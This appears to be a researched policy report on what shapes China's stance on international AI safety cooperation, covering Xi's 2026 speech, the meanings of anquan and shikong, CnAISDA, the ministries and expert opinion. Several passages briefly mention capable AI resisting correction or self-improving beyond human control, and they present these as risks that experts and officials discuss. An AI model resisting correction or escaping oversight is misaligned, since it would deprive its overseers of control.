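# What shapes China's position on international AI safety cooperation

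## What has China said and signed on AI safety?

Since 2023, Chinese officials have called for AI to stay under human control. In July 2026, China and its partners founded an intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China has also agreed with the United States on an AI dialogue and an incident channel. But it rejects calls to slow AI development, and its officials suspect that other governments may use safety rules to contain China. Chinese companies now build models close to the most capable in the world, so an arrangement without China would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

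### Terms, and the weight of a statement

Much of the difficulty in interpreting Chinese statements comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety", in the sense of freedom from accidents and malfunction, and "security", in the sense of protection against attack and, in official usage, against threats to political stability. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for reforming Chinese technical vocabulary, gives the example of Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was later renamed the AI Security Institute. The usual Chinese translation is the same for both names. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned that this ambiguity often makes it unclear which extreme risks a Chinese writer means.

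The political sense of *anquan* appears in Chinese regulation. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, examined the AI *anquan* standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Some of the other risks match international lists. A Chinese official who promises *anquan* AI may therefore mean a model that does not malfunction, one that hackers cannot subvert, one that does not question the Party, or all of these.

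Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) refers to AI systems acting in ways their operators cannot direct or stop. Researchers connect it with alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its makers intend, because a capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction. But people can worry about loss of control without worrying about alignment, because operators can also lose control of a badly secured system when criminals take it over.

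How far a text commits a government depends on its form as well as its wording. A speech shows what a government wants others to hear, and it can drop a phrase from the next speech without breaking a promise. A declaration carries more weight because several governments agree on the wording and can press one another to honor it, but that pressure is only political. UN General Assembly resolutions on matters like AI are also non-binding recommendations. A binding commitment requires a treaty or another instrument in which states accept obligations under international law. China's main multilateral texts on AI safety contain no such obligation. The agreement that founded WAICO comes closest in form, but its declared purpose is to spread AI to developing countries.

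### The record from 2023 to 2025

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, according to the United Nations page *Artificial Intelligence*. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador, proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fair access, open cooperation and peaceful use (Zhang, 2023). He was more specific about controllability than any of the Chinese-drafted texts of the following two years. He asked for AI to be evaluated over its whole life cycle, so that people could always "press the stop button at critical moments", and for warning and response mechanisms and assurance that machines would not kill autonomously.

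Zhang addressed these requests to "the international community" and called them preliminary observations. China itself promised only to take part in further work. From the start, China also combined its concern about control of AI with complaints about containment. In the same speech, Zhang accused "a certain developed country", clearly meaning the United States, of building exclusive clubs to obstruct others' technology.

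Three months later Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), mentions human control once, in a paragraph on testing. It makes "R&D entities", meaning companies and laboratories, responsible for maintaining that control, but gives states no matching duty. Its firmest language is about access. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that China opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The ministry also supported discussions within the UN framework on an international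 institution to govern AI.

No other state had to agree to the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Zhang sent it to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October 2023 as an annex to a letter, in which he asked only that it be circulated as a General Assembly document, a step that involves no vote.

China next endorsed a declaration led by Britain, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-seven other countries, including the United States, and the European Union also endorsed it. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and attributes part of the risk to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is the clearest acknowledgement of the alignment problem that China has endorsed, as none of the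 Chinese-drafted texts described here names alignment as a source of danger in this way.

The signatories made modest commitments. They "resolve" to sustain cooperation on identifying and understanding frontier risks and to act "as appropriate", and each country may set its own policies according to national circumstances. The declaration has no thresholds, deadlines or inspections. It places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier models.

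In 2024 China focused on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping developing countries acquire AI skills, computing power and applications. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) began as a Chinese draft, and the UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July. The resolution encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to share knowledge, train people and transfer technology on mutually agreed terms. It covers only non-military AI. Its goals include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but it contains nothing about systems escaping human control.

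China's greatest success in winning support was its UN resolution on closing the AI gap, which the United States backed. The resolution had over 140 sponsors, according to ABC News's *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, thanked Washington for its positive role but also attacked a proposed US rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI. The resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits China's complaint without naming any country.

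China released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, a yearly industry and policy gathering in Shanghai. Safety is the tenth of its thirteen points, after infrastructure, data, energy and the use of AI in public services. The safety measures are sensible and fairly specific: risk assessment, a testing system, tracing of AI services, and sharing information about threats. A later point proposes platforms through which countries could recognise one another's safety assessments. The plan lists "controllability" among its general aims but omits the phrase "human control", which the 2023 Initiative used. It calls on "all parties" to act and sets no schedule for China or anyone else.

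Senior officials voiced alarm in this period. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", a large danger that people see and ignore. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American body that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, collects this remark and many others. But Xi's own language stayed mild. At the November 2025 summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, he asked for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" and then turned to closing the digital divide (Xi, *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, 2025).

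### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

On 8 July 2026, Xi told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". The consultancy Trivium China, in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), read this as a shift in his view of AI from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". On 17 July, Xi opened the World AI Conference, attending in person for the first time.

The speech was also unusual because its full text was public. Rebecca Arcesati, who heads technology research at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's most substantial earlier speeches on AI came from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's leading body. Outsiders saw only summaries of those speeches.

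In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) grouped his proposals into four observations. First, he called AI a new engine of the world economy and urged countries to encourage open source and wide application. Second, he addressed security and control. Third, he asked that AI not erode the diversity of civilisations. Fourth, he called for a consensus-based framework for global governance "at an early date", an important role for the UN, and help for the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

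In his second observation, the one safety researchers quote, Xi asked states to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI and to develop laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence, he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Han Guan Ng and Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press took this as an objection to American restrictions on technology, and the headline of their report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), describes him as chiding the United States for its curbs. MIRI's compilation quotes the passage on human control but stops just before the sentence on national security, which makes Xi sound more single-minded about safety than he was.

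In the bilingual edition of Xi's speech, the word *anquan* occurs five times in the second observation alone, first meaning the safety of AI systems and then the security of rival states, without any sign that the meaning has changed. Later in the speech, Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). The official English says that China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight.

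Xi raised loss of control at the very end. With AI advancing "at a staggering speed", he said, governance must become precise and effective, and countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence uses a "the more … the more" construction, meaning that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly measures against *shikong* (loss of control) need improving. Xi treated the speed as a given to which safeguards must adapt, and did not suggest reducing it. He also did not specify who might lose control of what, which Chinese grammar allows a speaker to leave open.

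In the speech, Xi made three commitments with numbers or named partners, all on capacity-building. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, build AI application centres with six regional and intergovernmental groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. On safety, Xi promised to keep improving China's own laws and norms, but he gave no date or standard by which others could check this.

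### What "control" means

Arcesati considered the reference to *shikong* (loss of control) the new element. "Controllable" (可控) has long been common in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thinks *shikong* probably means the risk of AI systems running amok. Xi had warned about future technologies in general in January 2026, but the Shanghai speech was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and he made it in public.

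She stopped short of concluding that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment. The best hint that they do is the word 内生, officially translated as "inherent" and literally meaning "arising from within", which may point to flaws in the models themselves. She contrasted this with an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech. In that essay, human control includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI, a much broader idea than keeping a superintelligent system in check.

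In one line of the speech that sounds like a reference to alignment, Xi wanted "humanity's common values" to shape the values of AI. This is weak evidence of a technical concern with alignment, because the line comes under mutual learning between civilisations, where the question is whose culture a model reflects.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, gave more weight to where the risks appeared in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only briefly. Lu linked its greater prominence to the progress of Chinese models. In Lu's account, Beijing could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while they lagged, but now that they are near the frontier, it must engage with others' fears to claim global leadership. Lu left open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. On the Sinica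 Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech*, two American specialists on Chinese technology policy discussed how China's safety community has moved from bias and deepfakes towards weapons risks and loss of control. That makes it more likely that the people around the policy process know the international meaning of the term, but it does not establish what Xi meant by it.

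The cautious reading seems better. Xi now presents AI that escapes human direction as something governments should prepare for, and he did not need the word *shikong* if he meant only censorship or hacking. But a single clause without a subject is not enough to show that he has a theory of misaligned AI. Arcesati suggests judging the speech by whether it leads to more technical safety research or merely to tighter control of the industry.

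The government has used the phrase inconsistently. The official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps the passage on human control but omits the sentence on loss of control, though this may mean little because summaries have to cut something. Within two months, the government used the phrase again. On 15 September, after several prominent figures in American AI had warned of catastrophe and called for a slower pace, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The authorities had released a new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework the day before. Guo had been asked about slowing down but did not address it. He answered that no single country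 or enterprise could develop effective solutions on its own, according to People's Daily's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

### What has stayed the same and what has moved

Much of what sounded new in July 2026 dated from 2023, when Zhang had already asked for early warning, emergency response and a means of stopping AI. China's view of the UN's role has hardly changed either. Zhang supported its "central coordinating role" in 2023, and the 2025 plan called it the "main channel". Throughout, China has given development at least as much prominence as safety. It has also consistently objected to blocs, and has lately extended that objection to the market for AI products. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, ambassador Jia Guide said that countries must be free to choose their AI products without pressure to take sides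 (Zhang Jiahao, 2026, *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*).

Human control is a constant in China's statements on AI safety, but the emphasis on it has not grown steadily. In the Security Council in 2023, China spoke vividly of a "stop button". Human control then took up only one clause in the Initiative and was reduced to the word "controllability" in the 2025 plan. It returned in 2026, in the language of *shikong* (loss of control).

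The clearest change is that Xi now speaks on the subject himself. Officials throughout the Chinese system study and repeat his wording, whereas an ambassador's words in New York bind nobody in Beijing. China's requests have also become more specific. In the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by the news outlet Jiemian, China as host asked leading AI companies everywhere to develop with prudence, fit large models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It also asked that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have defined limits of authority and traceable behaviour, and it warned of threats to power grids, finance and telecommunications. A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting and commits none of the participants. Days later, a Chinese position paper at the UN proposed a global standard for testing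 the cybersecurity risk of large models, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026). This is the closest China has come to proposing a mechanism that negotiators could draft.

China has also changed which institutions it prefers. In 2023 it backed talks within the UN framework on a body to govern AI. By 2026 it had founded its own body in Shanghai, while still insisting that the UN remain central.

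China's statements in autumn 2026 suggest that how it talks about controlling AI depends on the audience. Xi spoke twice at the APEC meetings in Shenzhen in November. In *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific* (2026), addressed to business leaders, he presented AI as a field for partnership and growth. The next day, in *Building an Asia-Pacific Community and Writing a New Chapter* (2026), he called it an engine of "innovation-driven growth" and urged its broad application, without mentioning loss of control. On 24 November, Fu Cong addressed the Security Council on technology and conflict. According to People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he warned that AI could drive escalation, named the UN as the main channel for governing technology and repeated the complaint about overstretching national security.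 The report does not mention a stop button.

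## Who in China shapes the position?

China's statements on AI vary by speaker as well as by audience. The diplomats, trade officials, science administrators and university professors who represent the country abroad have different jobs at home. Xi and a few other leaders set the direction, ministries decide most of the detail, and a small group of scholars has supplied much of the vocabulary about catastrophic risk.

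### Leaders, ministries and companies

The Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of people at the top of the Party, can settle any policy it chooses, but it seems to leave most of the details of AI to others. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) concluded that Xi's speeches give the general direction, while neither he nor the Party appears to intervene directly in the specifics. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues broad strategies, which the paper compares to wish lists. The council's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 without specifying how. Ministries then write the rules, often without direct input from above.

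Xi has become more vocal since that study appeared in April 2025. In DigiChina's forum on his July 2026 speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China judged that AI regulation is now a substantially higher priority within the government. She expected stricter rules on what Chinese companies can release.

China's ministries disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, favours tighter control, largely because its main task is policing online content. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology generally want lighter rules because their task is to promote research and industry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, has recently taken a larger role in AI policy. Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that a public backlash against a particular use of AI strengthens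 the regulators, while foreign competition or weak growth strengthens the bodies that promote the industry. Beijing's response to a foreign government may therefore depend on which ministries have more influence at the time.

Much of the technical detail comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its guidelines are not binding, so officials can use them to try out a rule before committing to it. More than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's working group on AI safety standards in Shanghai in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). They discussed 16 proposed national standards.

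Companies also have most of their influence through such bodies. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, observed that Chinese executives are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate, and that academics fill the government's advisory bodies instead. But SenseTime, Tencent and Xiaomi have had people on a national standards committee, and Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped launch an AI security committee under the internet regulator in 2023. The industry ministry guides a large AI industry alliance, and a former vice minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

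It is easier to infer what the companies want than to document it. One clue is a *Science* article by Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised in 2025. They argued for simpler, more consistent rules and praised the existing exemptions for research and open-source models, but accepted "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones to cause extreme harm.

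The military's preferences are the hardest to identify. It has representatives on a high-level group that oversees the ministries responsible for AI policy, but the main commitments on military AI have come from Xi and reveal very little about what Chinese officers think. In November 2024 he agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two years later he and President Trump agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

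### Who represents China in which forum

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China at the United Nations. On 28 September 2026, a journalist asked ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the new dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. Guo welcomed further exchanges with Washington but repeated that the UN was the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The ministry also promoted WAICO before its founding. Foreign Minister Wang Yi reported on preparations for the organization in June 2026 while presenting a white paper on global governance, according to Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026).

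Other ministries lead elsewhere. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher, to the Bletchley summit in 2023. It sent a more senior politician, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*.

Trade officials now handle China's AI talks with the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent chaired the first round in September 2026, and the two governments scheduled another for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as part of the economic and trade consultations, in which the same delegations discussed tariff cuts and a joint investment council, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*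 (2026).

A vice premier can get several ministries to act, which an ambassador or a professor cannot. But officials who negotiate AI risk alongside tariffs can make concessions on one to gain on the other, and a trade dispute could halt both sets of talks. Foreign scientists who want to compare methods for testing models need to talk instead to researchers in China's universities and state-backed laboratories, who understand the problem but cannot commit the government to anything.

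### From a scholar's paper to a leader's speech

The demand that AI remain under human control can be traced through the Chinese system from 2021 onwards. That year Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, and several colleagues published a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across most tasks. They argued that such a system might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Gao sits on several government advisory bodies and, as of 2024, was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, a meeting where an expert briefs the Party's top leaders.

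In September 2021, a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua University, issued six ethical norms for AI. One was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were guidance from a single ministry, and Sheehan warned against treating them as the leadership's view. But two years later, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words about human control, and Xi used them again in Shanghai in 2026.

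The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In September, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and require companies to report significant ones to regulators. The worst level includes large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. The guidelines do not mention loss of control. So the leaders' general warning became a procedure for handling false content, data leaks and cyberattacks, which Chinese regulators already knew how to manage.

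Technical standards often follow a leader's statement and give it practical content. For example, the stated purpose of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 was to implement Xi's 2023 Initiative. The committee also published the framework in English, which it rarely does.

Some expert proposals stall before the government adopts them. The State Council promised a draft AI law in its work plans for both 2023 and 2024, and scholars wrote model versions of one. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released its second version in 2024, drawing partly on the EU's AI Act and partly on Chinese court rulings. The government then gave priority to the economy, and the law was delayed. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added one article on AI, which supports research and better risk monitoring but creates no new obligations for developers.

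Once Xi has spoken, experts help spread his message. Wei Kai, who directs an AI institute at a government-backed research academy, told state television after the Shanghai speech that it showed the "great importance" China attaches to AI governance, according to Fudan University. Remarks like this are not evidence of independent advice, but they suggest why a scholar who hopes to be heard in future would phrase a proposal in the leadership's terms.

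### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best-documented case of experts getting something they wanted. It is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that work to reduce AI risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs CnAISDA's origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

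In their account, the new foreign institutes gave a group of well-connected Chinese experts a model and an opportunity. The group includes Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a security centre at Tsinghua; and Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics and safety at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke in favour of a national institute. The next month the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for a system to supervise AI safety and listed it near food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief.

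Several groups then competed for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng presented a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but months passed without an official announcement. Meanwhile other governments had formed an international network of safety institutes without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted CnAISDA as a bid to take part in it. CnAISDA's founders presented the institute in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit.

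The founders of the China AI Safety and Development Association made it a network of existing institutions. The eight initiators include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues think this form suited the government because it did not have to pick a winner among rival institutions or give any of them authority over Chinese companies. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks. The association's Chinese name includes the word for "network" and puts development before safety, while its English name puts safety first.

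CnAISDA's mandate is mainly to represent China abroad and advise the government at home. In a document shared in Paris, its founders called for the UN to be the central platform, with safety institutes exchanging practices alongside it. They also called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", stronger language than China's diplomats normally use. But the association had no staff or budget of its own in 2025, whereas Britain's institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its legal relationship with the state was also unclear. By October 2025 an official of the planning commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

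Singer and colleagues call the founding a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophe. They also conclude that the government probably supported the group mostly to take part in global discussions, and that the group holds a minority position in a policy community that prioritizes growth. They leave open whether it can change rules inside China. Writing in AI Frontiers four months later, they still find little substantive action.

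The association has since kept to its international role. In July 2026 it brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to a closed discussion in Shanghai on how to evaluate frontier models and recognise one another's standards. Members of US and British delegations attended. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an announcement from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes CnAISDA as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

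### What Chinese experts think

Yao is among the most alarmed. At the 2024 World AI Conference he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. He also signed that year's open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments.

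Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the same letter but is more hopeful. He wrote in 2015 that a machine "super brain" might be less narrow-minded than humanity, and he has since predicted that human-level AI will arrive around 2045. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a study of three prominent researchers, describes how he later argued for speeding up work on defences rather than slowing down capabilities. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, thinks safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", because plotting one against the other would give a line at 45 degrees. His laboratory has done some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

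Others doubt that catastrophe is near, or think the discussion starts from the wrong risks. Gao described AGI as a distant possibility in 2024, three years after co-writing the paper on its dangers. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant unreliable neural networks, biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and at the time he dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons. He has also warned that machines more intelligent than humans would escape control. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

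Sceptics are probably more common than this list suggests. Logogram chose scientists who speak often about safety, and a researcher who finds the subject far-fetched has little reason to give speeches on it. Policy advisers in Beijing often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

Most of the experts' remarks that Logogram collected were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and were not promoted abroad, so their main purpose is unlikely to have been to reassure foreigners. The experts' sincerity is still open to question, because Chinese scholars avoid contradicting settled Party policy, and some may discuss AI risk to join an international circle of far-sighted scientists. Concern about loss of control also extends beyond computer scientists. Li Yan, who directs an institute at one of China's leading national security think tanks, warned of it in a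 2025 interview that was otherwise sharply critical of the United States.

Xue Lan's July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, shows how an expert can combine worry about AI with loyalty to the leadership. Xue sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and broad effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He was particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it might become. He said this "is a stage that must be avoided". He noted that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause, but did not join them. He also praised Xi's foresight and said there was little reason at present to expect more from the United States.

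In the same interview Xue said that China has some of the world's most positive attitudes to AI. He attributed this to Europeans and Americans remembering how painful earlier industrial revolutions were, while China received those technologies when they were already mature. Xue gave no survey figures, and people can be eager to use AI while also fearing that it might escape control. Open letters are also a poor guide to what researchers think, because famous scientists' signatures do not show how many of their colleagues agree.

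### Did the experts move the leaders?

The order of events supports the view that experts influence the leadership's position. Chinese scientists were discussing catastrophic risk in the late 2010s, when the leadership said little about it. Xue's committee wrote about human control two years before the idea appeared in Xi's Initiative. Singer and colleagues also saw the April 2025 Politburo session as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

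But leaders may have picked the advice that suited a course they had already chosen, and the ministries decide which scholars sit on their committees. Xi called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI as early as 2018, before any of these documents. Sheehan thinks that leaders who used such phrases in those years were mostly concerned with national security and sovereign control over the technology. He also points out that Chinese officials feared exclusion from international rule-making, which gave them reason enough to attend Bletchley whatever they thought of the risks.

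Comparing what the experts asked for with what they received is one way to separate the two explanations. In 2023 Yao and Xue joined foreign scientists in urging large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Other scholars drafted a law. The government instead backed an association that speaks to foreigners, has no power over Chinese developers and costs the state very little. This fits a leadership that uses experts for its own ends.

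Wanting a seat at foreign summits does not fully explain China's position. The Third Plenum decision and the Politburo session both included AI safety in instructions to officials inside China, which would have been unnecessary if the government had only wanted that seat. Most plausibly, the experts made the leaders aware of more ways AI could go wrong, while the leaders kept control over how much China would give up to prevent them.

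## Which national interests pull China towards cooperation, and which away from it?

How much China's leaders would give up to prevent an AI disaster depends on what else they want from the technology. Six interests matter most: economic growth, political control, technological self-reliance, military strength, standing abroad, and protection from accidents and attacks. Almost all of them can pull China either towards cooperation or away from it, depending on what an agreement would restrict.

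### What China wants from AI

In March 2024 the Chinese premier's annual report proposed "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the whole economy, and the government issued a fuller policy on it in 2025. *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance* (Ren, 2025) describes its priorities as AI in industry, farming and services, AI in everyday products such as cars and phones, and trial uses in fields like education and medicine. The State Council has set a target of 70 percent AI penetration of society and the economy within two years, according to a late 2025 article by Alex Colville of the China Media Project.

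This programme is more about using AI than about building the most powerful system possible. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that speeds up many sectors, not artificial general intelligence (AGI). If he is right, the pursuit of growth need not rule out every safety agreement. A rule that covered only the training of a few extremely capable models would not restrict factory robots or hospital software. But leaders who are not aiming for AGI may also see little need for an agreement about it.

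China would lose much more from a rule against releasing powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Open source has been part of its development strategy since the 2021 five-year plan. Kendra Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, called the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. But she also noted that frontier models are expensive to train, which tempts companies to keep them closed and charge for them, and that releasing them becomes more dangerous as they become more powerful.

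AI could also threaten the political benefits of growth by displacing workers. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic article on China's role in AI governance, cites a McKinsey estimate that up to 100 million Chinese may have to change jobs by 2030, more than in any other country. Mass unemployment would endanger the social stability on which the Party's legitimacy partly rests. This gives Beijing a strong reason to regulate AI at home but little reason to sign international agreements, since it can manage its own labour market without foreign help.

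Political control has a similarly mixed effect. The Party already treats many kinds of data as important to national security and regime stability, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI carry fines and other penalties. A government that already has such rules can impose safety duties on companies fairly easily. It would find it much harder to let foreign inspectors examine training data or an international body decide which outputs are harmful, because either could expose or challenge its censorship.

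China's interest in self-reliance comes largely from its experience of foreign export restrictions. In 2015, the United States barred Intel and other chipmakers from supplying high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. The Netherlands later restricted exports of chip-making equipment by the Dutch company ASML, under American pressure. In Qiao-Franco and van Beek's account, such bans exposed risky dependencies and gave China the practical aim abroad of overcoming both the limits on its development and its isolation. Overcoming those limits is a reason for China to refuse any promise that would slow its chips or models, but overcoming its isolation is a reason to take part wherever others are writing rules.

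China depends less on foreign training for its AI researchers than on foreign chips. Ren cites a study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of more than 200 researchers connected with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Over half had never left China to study or work, and most of those with American experience had returned to China. Foreign governments seeking a safety commitment from China therefore have more to offer in chips than in expertise, though chips are what Washington least wants to give.

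Much less is publicly known about China's military interest. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. The understandings Xi reached with two American presidents, on nuclear weapons and on human involvement in military decisions, would not restrict most of these uses. Those agencies would probably resist a broader commitment, such as one covering cyber operations.

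Of China's national interests, international standing most clearly favours joining international talks. *Shaping AI's Future?* describes this interest as part of a long change in Chinese foreign policy. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, advised the country to keep a low profile and never claim leadership. After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese scholars increasingly argued that passivity left China under rules made by the West, and under Xi the principle became "striving for achievement". AI suits this ambition because the institutions that govern it are new. China has found it hard to reshape the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had decades to settle their rules before China became powerful.

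Colville gives international status even more weight. He reads the State Council's 2017 AI plan as treating stronger status as the main benefit, with security and growth secondary. Qiao-Franco and van Beek put economic development first. The difference matters to foreign negotiators because a government that mainly wants status may be satisfied with hosting a summit or founding an organisation, neither of which makes any model safer. Status and economic development also overlap. An official commentary on China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Colville quotes for the China Media Project, says the framework should "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI can expand globally.

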